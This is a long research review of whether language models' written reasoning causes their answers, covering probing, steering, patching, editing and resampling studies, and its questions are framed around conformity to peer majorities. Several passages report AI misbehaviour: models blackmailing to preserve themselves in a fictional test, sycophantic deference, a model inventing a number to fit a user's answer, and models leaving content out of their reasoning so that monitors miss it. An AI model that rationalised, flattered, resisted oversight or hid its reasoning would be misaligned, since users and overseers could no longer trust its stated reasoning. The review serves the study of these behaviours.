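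To control for general disruption, they instead added a random vector, drawn separately for each question, that was perpendicular to $w$ and had the same length. Pushes along $w$ flipped more answers than random pushes in every model and task. But random pushes also flipped many answers, and their flip rate levelled off at about half, as it would if the model were guessing. The contrast was clearest in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

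Cox and colleagues steered along $w$ only on questions the model had answered correctly, but added random vectors whether its answer had been right or wrong. Wrong answers are probably less stable, so including them should have made the random-vector control harder to outperform.

GPT-5-mini then judged the reasoning behind the answers that had flipped from right to wrong. Some of it was confabulation, in which a false premise leads logically to the steered answer. In one puzzle, the golfer Mel finished above Ada, but the steered model wrote that Ada finished above Mel and concluded that Ada had won. Other responses showed what Cox and colleagues call non-entailment, in which the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, a steered model repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called that statement implausible.

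The paper emphasises confabulation and non-entailment, but responses with both faults were more common than responses with either alone. When Cox and colleagues drew 200 of the classified responses at random to check the judge's consistency, 108 had both faults, 47 had only confabulation, 40 had only non-entailment, and the judge had called the other five sound. Responses with both faults became more common as the push grew stronger, so damage to the model probably contributed to many of the flips.

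### Rival explanations of the flips

Cox and colleagues argue that damage can't fully explain the flipped answers, because random pushes of the same size flipped fewer of them and a damaged model would be unlikely to fabricate a premise that fits its conclusion. The argument is convincing for the coherent responses.

Another explanation is that steering changes the answer indirectly, by changing what the model writes. Their reply to this is weaker. They cite the non-entailment cases, where the answer flipped although the reasoning still supported the original one. But this explanation predicts confabulation, which was slightly more common than non-entailment in the sample. In the golf puzzle, the false premise may well have produced the wrong answer.

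The non-entailment cases also have a simpler explanation. The researchers kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so steering may have selected the word "no" directly, regardless of the reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work stop steering before the answer. They argue that $w$ still represents something relevant to the answer, because they calculated it only from activations before the reasoning, and because the logit lens decodes it into words such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. That is reasonable for some models, but the decoded words for Gemma 2 2B on the same task include "severe", "heavy" and "fortawesome".

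The steering experiment also leaves open whether the activation at the prompt's final colon, where the probe had found the answer, had any influence. Steering began only after the prompt, so it never changed that activation. The experiment shows only that a direction found there can influence the model while it writes. To test the activation itself, a researcher would have to change it and leave all later positions alone.

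### Directions that awaken an unused pathway

A push can also change the answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this problem for patching along a single direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far the activations in runs A and B extend along it, patching from A into B gives

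$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 in run A and −1 in run B, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the answer if it were not zero, but it is zero in both runs. Neither number explains why the runs differ. Patching along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ adds (1, 1) to run B's activation of (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The answer changes because the second number is now 1, a state that occurs in neither run. A researcher could mistake this change for evidence that $v$ carries the information that distinguishes the runs.

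Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in an MLP layer, using the task about Mary and John. Patching along it appeared to change the model's information about the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing. They thought directions in the residual stream were less prone to the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that Wu and colleagues dispute Makelov and colleagues' interpretation.

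The direction that Cox and colleagues used is safer than the diagonal in the example because it is a difference between averages, which almost entirely cancels any number that stays the same in every run. A search for the largest effect on the answer finds directions like the diagonal. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained such a direction in a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, and it moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state did. This can happen if the rest of the state moves the answer in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend using the effect of replacing the whole state as a reference, but Cox and colleagues do not report that effect.

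Even an average difference can give misleading results when the push is several times its natural size. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions, including patches along a mean difference, moved activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part, but it can activate hidden pathways that happen to produce the expected answer. A random vector controls for general disruption, but not for a pathway that responds to one particular direction. Smaller pushes would help, as would the method of *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which moves activations along the curved surface where they naturally lie.

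### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Conformity involves an outside influence, which Cox and colleagues' questions lacked. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied models that reasoned after receiving a hint. They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, asking each question without a hint and with a hint toward each option in turn. The hint was either an expert's suggestion, an answer already written in the model's own turn, or a tag in the prompt's formatting that marked an option as correct.

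The responses fall into three groups based on a comparison of the two runs. A response is motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, resistant if it kept a different answer, and aligned if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. The prewritten answer produced the most motivated responses, which fits the strong effect of placing peers' words in a model's own turns. The formatting tag produced the fewest.

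Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes on the activations just before the reasoning. For expert hints and formatting tags, they excluded responses whose reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". The probes distinguished motivated responses from all others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. They distinguished motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the complete reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

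The label "motivated" shows only that the model would have answered differently without the hint, which is the hint's total effect. That conclusion is fairly secure. The models always picked the most probable token, so the two runs didn't differ by chance. If the extra text had changed close decisions regardless of which option it named, the models would often have switched to options other than the hinted one, and they seldom did.

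Mirtaheri and Belkin define motivated reasoning as rationalising "a pre-determined answer", but their labels can't establish that the answer was predetermined. A response counts as motivated whether the model's own argument for the hinted option led it to that answer or made no difference. The probes have therefore learned to predict deference, which can occur with or without post-hoc rationalisation.

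The probes may predict motivated responses without detecting a decision to follow the hint. To distinguish motivated from aligned responses, a probe only has to detect whether the hint disagrees with the answer the model would give alone. To pick out motivated responses from the rest, it could combine that disagreement with the model's uncertainty, since Zhu and colleagues found that less confident models conform more. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not intervene on the activations, and they leave open which features the probes use and whether those features have any causal role.

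They also trained probes to identify the hinted option. At the end of the reasoning, these probes were more than 86 per cent accurate in Qwen and Gemma, and less accurate in Llama. Accuracy stayed high even when the model had not followed the hint, so being able to decode the majority's letter from a model's activations does not show that the model has adopted that answer.

In one example, Qwen answered MMLU questions that came with an expert's hint. Probes identified the hinted option 99 per cent of the time when the reasoning began, almost at the chance level of 25 per cent midway through, and 95 per cent of the time at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. If so, the hint could be affecting the answer directly at that point, without going through the reasoning. The hint may still have mattered midway through, because each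 probe examined a single position, where the model may have been representing only the word it was about to write. The hint was still in the prompt, and attention could retrieve it at any time.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for early decisions in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two reasoning models trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. The models received a request and usually a list of tools, such as a weather service, and decided whether to call one. Before any reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on each of two benchmarks. About 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, the probes' accuracy dipped, and then it recovered. Their prediction before the reasoning matched their prediction at the end of it more than 80 per cent of the time.

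A probe could predict tool calls accurately here without detecting a decision in the model. If a prompt asks for a song and no available tool plays music, a tool call is unlikely, and anyone could predict that from the prompt. One of the two benchmarks combined a set of requests that the tools could handle with a separate set that they could not. As in the study by Sahoo and colleagues, a probe might have learned to recognise which set a request came from. A classifier that used only the prompt's text would show how much of the accuracy comes from such clues.

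The steering results are better evidence of a causal role. Esakkiraja and colleagues added the average difference between tool and no-tool activations, multiplied by up to 12 or 30, while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. At the strongest setting, this flipped between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions made after reasoning. As a control, they added a similarly large direction for a different decision, between true and false, and it flipped none. This control is stricter than a random vector in one respect, because the direction is meaningful for that other decision.

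In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the volume tool was available, and that it should therefore set the volume to 100. Of the 58 cases where steering flipped Qwen's decision towards a tool call and two judge models agreed on how its reasoning had changed, 53 relied on invented facts or intentions.

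Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation after the fact. But they also steered Qwen with its reasoning switched off, and those results suggest a different interpretation.

| Decisions flipped in Qwen3-4B at the strongest setting | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| First benchmark, away from a tool call | 49% | 18% |
| First benchmark, towards a tool call | 62% | 29% |
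| Second benchmark, away from a tool call | 26% | 20% |
| Second benchmark, towards a tool call | 53% | 27% |

Steering flipped more decisions when the model reasoned than when it did not. If the reasoning only justified a decision that steering had already fixed, steering should have worked about as well without it. The invented premises may have helped to produce the decision, or the effect of steering may have built up over the many extra token positions where the researchers applied it. Either way, much of the effect seems to have passed through the token positions of the reasoning.

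Cox and colleagues also tried their method on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The early answer was harder to read than in the other models, except on anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Even there, steering had a negligible effect. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering experiments because it sends each token through only some of its parts, which they thought required a different technique. The failure may therefore have more to do with the method than with the model.

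### Easy questions and hard ones

How early an answer becomes readable seems to depend heavily on how hard the question is for the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, on plain questions. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: with a probe on the activations so far, with a prompt that forced the model to answer at once, and with another language model that read the text and reported whether the text had indicated an answer.

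On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the reader became as accurate only much later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three began with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks contrasted less for GPT-OSS-120B, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU, smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 generally reached a readable answer later, presumably because the questions were harder for them.

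They call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps deliberating in writing without revealing an answer its activations already favour. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 considered all four options three times, even though the probe's confidence in one of them had been above 90 per cent since the end of the prompt. The probe's confidence stayed above 90 per cent throughout 215 of 522 MMLU responses. These responses contained fewer than half as many moments of doubt or sudden realisation per step as the others (0.020 against 0.045).

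This shows that the text often doesn't reveal the answer the model is about to give. It doesn't show that the text had no influence, or that the model would have kept its answer when given a contrary argument. On a question about Python code, for example, the probe first predicted option B, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent as the model reasoned. At step 38, the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3, not Python 2, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. The answer could therefore still change after the probe reached 90 per cent confidence.

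Results depend heavily on the type of probe. A web summary of the study, Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, reports that probes combining activations from many positions were 88 per cent accurate on MMLU, averaged over the reasoning. Linear probes on single positions never exceeded 32 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes also used one position at a time, which may partly explain why they found answers hard to read midway through the reasoning.

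### Arithmetic that the model settles as it writes

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, tested directly whether an early result survives contrary reasoning. They used small arithmetic problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+4; A=?". Before Qwen2.5-7B began to reason, probes could read B, which takes one step, with 99.7 per cent accuracy, but A, which takes two steps, with only 54.7 per cent. Accuracy for A rose to 100 per cent during the reasoning. Most of the other models they tested showed the same pattern.

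Kudo and colleagues then took a problem where B=2+4 and replaced the activations from which B was readable with those from a problem where B=2+3. When the model wrote its own reasoning, it gave the second problem's answer, 6 instead of 7, in all 2,000 cases. When the researchers made it keep its original written steps, it still answered 7 in all 2,000 cases. The early activations influenced the answer only through the reasoning that the model wrote.

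By this test, the early state was a leaning, but the test was easy. The written steps had already reduced the problem to 1+6, so the model only had to add the two numbers. The replaced activations also included those at the digit that differed between the two problems, so the patch may have changed which digit the model copied into its working more than any value of B it had already computed. A model could much more easily ignore what it has written in an argument about Kant.

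### A version with a majority

The paired prompts that Mirtaheri and Belkin used would adapt well to studying majority pressure. A model would answer each multiple-choice question alone, then again after six peers had all given the same wrong answer, with a separate run for each wrong option. It would reason before every answer. The researchers would train a probe at the last position of the prompt to predict the model's final answer, and test it on new questions.

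The probe's training data would need to include many runs in which the model resisted its peers. Otherwise, a probe that had only learned to detect which letter the peers chose would appear to predict the model's answer. The probe should also be clearly more accurate than a prediction based on the prompt's text and the model's confidence when it answered alone.

The next step would be to change the early state without exaggerating it. Suppose the correct answer is D, and the peers choose A in one run and B in another. The researchers could copy the whole activation at the last position of the prompt, across all layers, from the B run into the A run, and then let the model reason without further interference. If it still answers A, then probably either the state the probe read predicted the answer without causing it, or the model reread the peers' answer in the prompt while it was writing.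 Replacing the activations at the peers' messages as well would help to distinguish these possibilities.

If the model answers B instead, the early state has influenced the answer. The researchers would then return to the original run, in which the model answered A, and add a sound argument for D that doesn't name the letter. A switch to D would mean that the peers had only inclined the model toward A. If the model still answered A, and the same argument persuaded it when no peers were present, that would be good evidence that the majority had fixed the answer before the reasoning began.

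## Altering the reasoning to see whether the answer follows

Since at least 2023, researchers have changed a model's prompt or its reasoning to see what happens to the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues changed only the prompt. In some prompts a user suggested a wrong answer, and in others every worked example had (A) as its answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 reasoned before answering, and their accuracy on 13 hard tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias. The experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning helped change the answers.

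In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, inserted a mistake, reworded it or replaced it with dots. The effect depended heavily on the task. Cutting the reasoning short often changed answers to algebra problems, but rarely changed answers to easy science questions. Larger models tended to depend less on their reasoning than smaller ones. Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which is a natural interpretation but could be wrong.

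### Unchanged answers and recomputed answers

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 in writing, and a researcher deletes the written steps and makes it answer immediately. If it still answers 408, its activations may have held 408 before it wrote anything, or it may have done the multiplication only when forced to answer, since the question was still in the prompt. The researcher can't tell which happened from the answer alone.

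The same applies to a majority, because the peers' message remains when a researcher deletes the reasoning, and the model can read it again as it answers. Cox and colleagues' dots left most answers unchanged, and many of the agents in Batra and colleagues' debates gave their new answer when forced to skip their reasoning. Both results show that the model could reach the answer without that reasoning, but not that it had already done so in the ordinary run.

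Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, recommends testing the model without reasoning before testing it with damaged reasoning. If the model is about as accurate without reasoning as with it, its resistance to damaged reasoning doesn't show whether it normally uses what it writes. The equivalent control in a conformity experiment is to measure how often the model defers when it has to answer immediately. If it already defers on 90 per cent of questions, there is little room for its reasoning to make a difference.

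### Damaging one step at a time

Deleting everything is a crude test, so later studies have damaged single steps. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed one step (15 × 2 = 30 became 15 × 2 = 32, for instance), removed everything after it, and measured how far the correct answer still led its closest rival. Their score is the percentage of that lead which the damage destroys:

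$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{L_{\text{intact}} - L_{\text{damaged}}}{|L_{\text{intact}}|}$$

$L$ is the gap between the two answers' scores, divided by the typical spread of the model's scores so that different models are comparable. A result of 100 means the damage eliminated the lead, and a negative result means the damage increased it.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
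|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 96.7 | 96.1 | 61.5 |
| Logic puzzles | 20.6 | 84.3 | −52.5 |

Gemma solved 99 per cent of the logic puzzles, although its own lead grew when the reasoning was wrong. Ye and colleagues infer that it had computed the answers in advance and that the reasoning only distracted it. But Gemma could equally have worked out each puzzle from the question when it answered.

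Ye and colleagues also report that steps matter less after a "reasoning horizon" 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the reasoning. On the arithmetic problems, damaging step 5 or 6 of 8 did the most harm. But on the logic puzzles, damaging the last step did the most harm in two of the three models, so those models showed no such decline. Where late steps do matter less, the earlier ones may already have settled the answer. They acknowledge that their design can't distinguish this from the model not using what it writes.

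These tests are also harder to interpret when the reasoning ends by stating the answer. Worked solutions to arithmetic problems often end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia damaged the last third of such solutions, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When the answer line had already been removed, the same damage lowered accuracy by 4 points. Garcia then gave models correct working that ended in a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer from that line in 63 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for Phi-4, which has 14 billion, and about 1 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B.

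Most of the models in the conformity experiments are small enough for this to matter. If a researcher changed the end of the Kant paragraph from "the right action itself" to "a good will", the answer would probably change from A to D. That would show that the answer depends on the paragraph's last line, but the argument about duty might still have had no effect.

### Replacing the activations over the reasoning

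Researchers can leave the words alone and replace the activations at their positions. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues summarise the result of such patches in a mediation index. At each layer, they take the activations at the positions of the reasoning from a run without any reasoning and copy them into a run with it. They record how much this lowers the log-probability of a reference answer, and call the drop $\Delta_{\text{reasoning}}$. They then do the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning, which gives $\Delta_{\text{control}}$. The index for that layer is

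$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{reasoning}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

and they set it to zero when both drops are tiny. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 3 and patching elsewhere lowers it by 1, the index is 2/4, or 0.5.

On general-knowledge questions that take several steps, the average influence over all layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model trained to reason. It was 0.0065 for the ordinary Phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, and zero for Qwen3-4B. In most models, any influence came mainly from a narrow band of layers.

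A low index is hard to interpret, both because earlier layers may already have moved the information elsewhere and because the control positions include the question. If damaging the question and damaging the reasoning each lower the log-probability by 3, the index is zero even though the reasoning matters a great deal.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* also tested Qwen3-4B and reached nearly the opposite result. The prompt listed invented facts about made-up names, and the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each name it reached. For each written name, the researchers ran a second prompt with one fact changed, so that the model wrote a different name at that step. They copied the activations at the new name into the original run and let the model continue. A step counted as load-bearing only if the final answer changed to the one that followed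 from the new name.

By this standard, the answer depended on 76.9 per cent of the steps when the researchers patched layer 8. Putting the same activations at random positions produced the target answer 11.3 per cent of the time. Qwen3-1.7B's answers depended on a smaller share of the steps, which fell from 68.4 per cent in chains of two facts to 29.7 per cent in chains of six.

The two studies used different tasks as well as different measures. A model has to look up each made-up name because it can't know them in advance, but it may remember the answer to a general-knowledge question. Questions about Kant are closer to general-knowledge questions.

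Editing the written name changed the answer to the target in 88.2 per cent of cases, which the paper takes as evidence that text editing overstates how much the model depends on its steps. But the patch may just as well understate this dependence, because it leaves the old name in the text, and information about that name can reach later positions through the first eight layers, before the patch takes effect. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt, which should have changed every answer, worked only 83 per cent of the time.

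### Edits that change how the model works

An edit may also change the dependence it is meant to measure. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers. They prepared 256 workings in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the working is 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. They then changed a digit that the next step depended on, for example by replacing 511 with 611, and checked whether the model wrote 641 or 541 as the next result.

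On average, the model gave the result that followed from the altered number 39.3 per cent of the time. When the altered number came near the end of the reasoning, the model only had to repeat the finished sum, but it repeated the altered sum only about half of the time. Kang and colleagues conclude that in the other half it had already settled on its answer independently of the reasoning. This goes a little too far, because 111 + 435 was still in the prompt and most of the working was intact, so the model could have added the numbers again.

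They also let the model continue freely after the edit and sorted 60 of the results by hand. In 73.3 per cent, the model identified the error and corrected it. In 3.3 per cent, it carried the error through to a wrong sum. In 10 per cent, it added roundabout steps that led back to the correct answer, such as turning 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325. In the remaining 13.3 per cent, the working led to a wrong sum but the model still gave the correct one. The roundabout steps look like clear rationalisation, but they occurred in runs where the researchers had edited the reasoning.

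A further experiment suggests that the model relies on the previous step in ordinary runs, and attends to it less once the step contains an error. Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention weights while it added other numbers in unedited runs, and imposed these weights on the edited runs. At the second addition, the model then gave the result that followed from the altered number 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent without imposed weights. Fixing the weights doesn't by itself explain the increase, because imposing weights recorded from other edited runs gave 14.7 per cent.

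This resembles the backup causes that Mueller describes, except that one wrong digit is enough to activate the backup. Tests that insert mistakes may therefore make reasoning look less important than it normally is. The effect is probably strongest in easy sums, where a mistake is obvious, but a model that knows the Kant passage might also discount a pasted argument for A.

### Letting the model write the replacement

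The general objection to editing a model's reasoning is that the model must then continue from words it would not have written, and its response to them may be weak evidence of how it treats its own words. Researchers usually address this by resampling, which means returning the model to some point in its reasoning and letting it write many new continuations from there.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Thought Branches*, using a fictional scenario where models tend to blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. They inserted sentences that might discourage the blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from another model or from the same model's other responses. For comparison, they resampled from the same point until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended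 meaning. The inserted sentences had effects close to zero, while the resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

However, a resampled sentence can also add content the researchers weren't looking for. A sentence that expresses doubt may also mention another plan, and the plan, rather than the doubt, may change the outcome. Such additions could account for some of the difference between the methods.

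A model also tends to restate a deleted thought a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the thought no longer reappeared, and then measured how much the decision had changed. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them made almost no difference to the decision, so the stated motive seems to have had little influence on it. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

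This method would suit reasoning that openly defers to a majority. Suppose a model writes, "three models agree, so I have probably misremembered." Researchers could resample the reasoning until it no longer mentions the other models anywhere, and count how often the model still gives their answer. If the rate hardly changes, that sentence did not lead the model to defer.

Resampling describes the range of reasoning a model might write, which is not quite the same as explaining one particular text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) instead takes one finished text, deletes its steps one at a time, and measures how much less probable the later steps become. This requires far less computation than resampling and examines the text a user reads. But the original objection applies here too, because the model would not have written the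 text with a step missing.

### The sentence at which a model gives in

Resampling can locate the point where a model starts to agree with a user. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) tested four reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions. The pressure came from a single user, who described a personal worry or loss over several messages and then suggested a wrong answer. The study used only questions that the model usually answered correctly without the conversation.

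For each sentence $s_k$ in the reasoning, they generated 20 continuations from just before it and 20 from just after it, and compared how often these ended in the correct answer:

$$\text{importance}(s_k) = \text{accuracy before } s_k - \text{accuracy after } s_k$$

A sycophantic anchor is a sentence that lowers accuracy by at least 50 percentage points. In one conversation, a user whose grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami suggested that plate boundaries cause tidal waves and sedimentation. The model's reasoning at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In the fifth sentence of its reasoning, the model mentioned the destroyed village and leaned towards tidal waves, and the log-odds of the correct answer over the user's fell from 5.4 to −2.4.

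These anchors are good evidence that what a model writes can affect whether it defers. The user's message is in the prompt in both cases, but the model usually reaches the correct answer when it continues from just before the anchor sentence and usually fails to when it continues from just after it. However, the sentence may not contain an argument. It may only announce a choice, which the model may then stick to.

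The number of anchors is puzzlingly high. Duszenko and colleagues report 1,462 in one model's 509 responses, but they found important anchors in only 87 per cent of its 101 sycophantic responses and 13 per cent of the rest, which averages about ten for each response that had any. Accuracy can't fall by 50 points more than twice unless it recovers in between, so either the accuracy estimates repeatedly rise and fall sharply or the count uses a looser definition of an anchor.

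They also argue that the prompt doesn't determine whether the model defers, because probes at the end of the prompt performed close to chance. Accuracy was close to chance only in the Llama-based model, at 55.1 per cent, where guessing would give 50. In the other three models it was between 63.2 and 68.3 per cent, not far below the 74 to 78 per cent that probes reached at the anchors. In those three, some sign that the model will defer seems to be present before the reasoning begins, although the reasoning makes it clearer.

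### A number chosen to fit the user's answer

Reasoning can change the answer and still be a rationalisation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces an example inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user asked for floor(5 × cos(23423)), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number, and said that working it out by hand had given 4. The model, which had no calculator, wrote that cos(23423) is 0.8, that 5 × 0.8 is 4, and that rounding down leaves 4, and told the user the answer was correct.

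The cosine of 23,423 is about 0.755 if the number is in radians, which makes the final answer 3. If it is in degrees, the cosine is about 0.921 and the final answer is 4, so the user may have been right. Neither cosine is 0.8, which differs from both in giving exactly 4 when multiplied by 5.

To find out where the number came from, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable approximation of the model and traced which of its features contributed to each word. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 both contributed to 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. They also found no sign of a real calculation on a similar problem without a suggested answer, where the model seemed to be guessing the cosine.

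Once the model has written 0.8, the next two steps follow by arithmetic. If a researcher changed 0.8 to 0.7, the product would be 3.5, and a model that followed its own working would answer 3. The reasoning would therefore pass a mediation test, as would the invented multiplication in which a model wrote 178 to reach its peers' answer.

Lindsey and colleagues recognised the rationalisation by tracing where 0.8 came from. Another check would be to change the user's answer to 3, because a model working backwards from 3 would need a cosine of at least 0.6 but below 0.8.

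This trace covers one prompt and describes an approximation of the model. Lindsey and colleagues say such traces give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The arithmetic also makes this case unusually easy to recognise, since only certain cosines lead to 4. Many premises could lead to a wrong answer about Kant, and a model that chose a premise to suit its peers might well choose a true one.

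### Models that need less written reasoning

Most of these tests used small models, which often have to write out their working to get a hard question right. Models' reliance on written working is changing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

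One of these properties is how much a model has to write. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

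*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) suggests why. Base models that predict text better can solve more without written reasoning, as can models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call their measures of these two abilities imperfect, but expect reasoning to become a poorer guide to what models do as models improve.

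For experiments on conformity, this makes an unchanged answer even less informative. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing out its reasoning can probably recompute most exam answers when someone deletes that reasoning. Questions that are harder for the model would restore some of the test's power, but following a majority is also more likely to be sensible on those questions. If a model can leave its peers out of its written reasoning on request, their absence is weak evidence that they had no influence. However, AISI's results concern explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this unprompted.

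### Swapping reasoning between runs with and without a majority

Swapping the model's reasoning between prompts would measure both the majority's direct effect on the answer and its indirect effect through the reasoning. On the Kant question, a researcher would have the model reason many times with the question alone and many times with six peers who all say A. The researcher would then paste each piece of reasoning into both prompts and make the model answer immediately, because the peers' message could influence any further writing. The rates of wrong answers in the four combinations of reasoning and prompt would give the two effects.

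The studies above suggest several precautions. The comparison runs should also contain pasted reasoning, taken from another run in the same condition, so that pasting itself doesn't cause a difference between the runs. The researcher should run each test twice, with and without the sentences that state the answer, because small models may follow those sentences and ignore the rest. The analysis should include the reasoning from every run, even those where the model resisted its peers.

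The swap is also a form of editing, so the pasted text may contain words the model would not have written in the new prompt. For example, a paragraph that begins "as the other agents point out" makes little sense in a prompt without other agents. The researcher can measure the probability the model assigns to each pasted text in its new prompt, and check whether the results hold for texts that are plausible in both prompts.

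None of the studies covered here has done this with a majority. Zaman and Srivastava calculated both effects for hints. Macar and colleagues moved reasoning in one direction only, from a prompt with a hint to one without. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model exam questions with a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and found 40 questions on which the note made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they picked one response that gave the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They pasted its reasoning into a prompt without the note, adding one sentence at a time, and generated 100 continuations from each point.

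As Macar and colleagues pasted more of the reasoning, the model gave the professor's answer more often, usually without a jump at any single sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many of the model's choices about what to recall and when to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had a hint.

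If a majority influences the model in the same way, looking for a single step where the model gave in would often be a mistake. But Macar and colleagues chose only reasoning that had ended in the professor's answer, and such reasoning would probably favour that answer in a new prompt even if the professor's opinion had not influenced it. For a fairer comparison, they could also have pasted in reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. They didn't paste reasoning written without the hint into the prompt with the hint, so their experiment can't show how often the model would have given the professor's answer despite sound reasoning.
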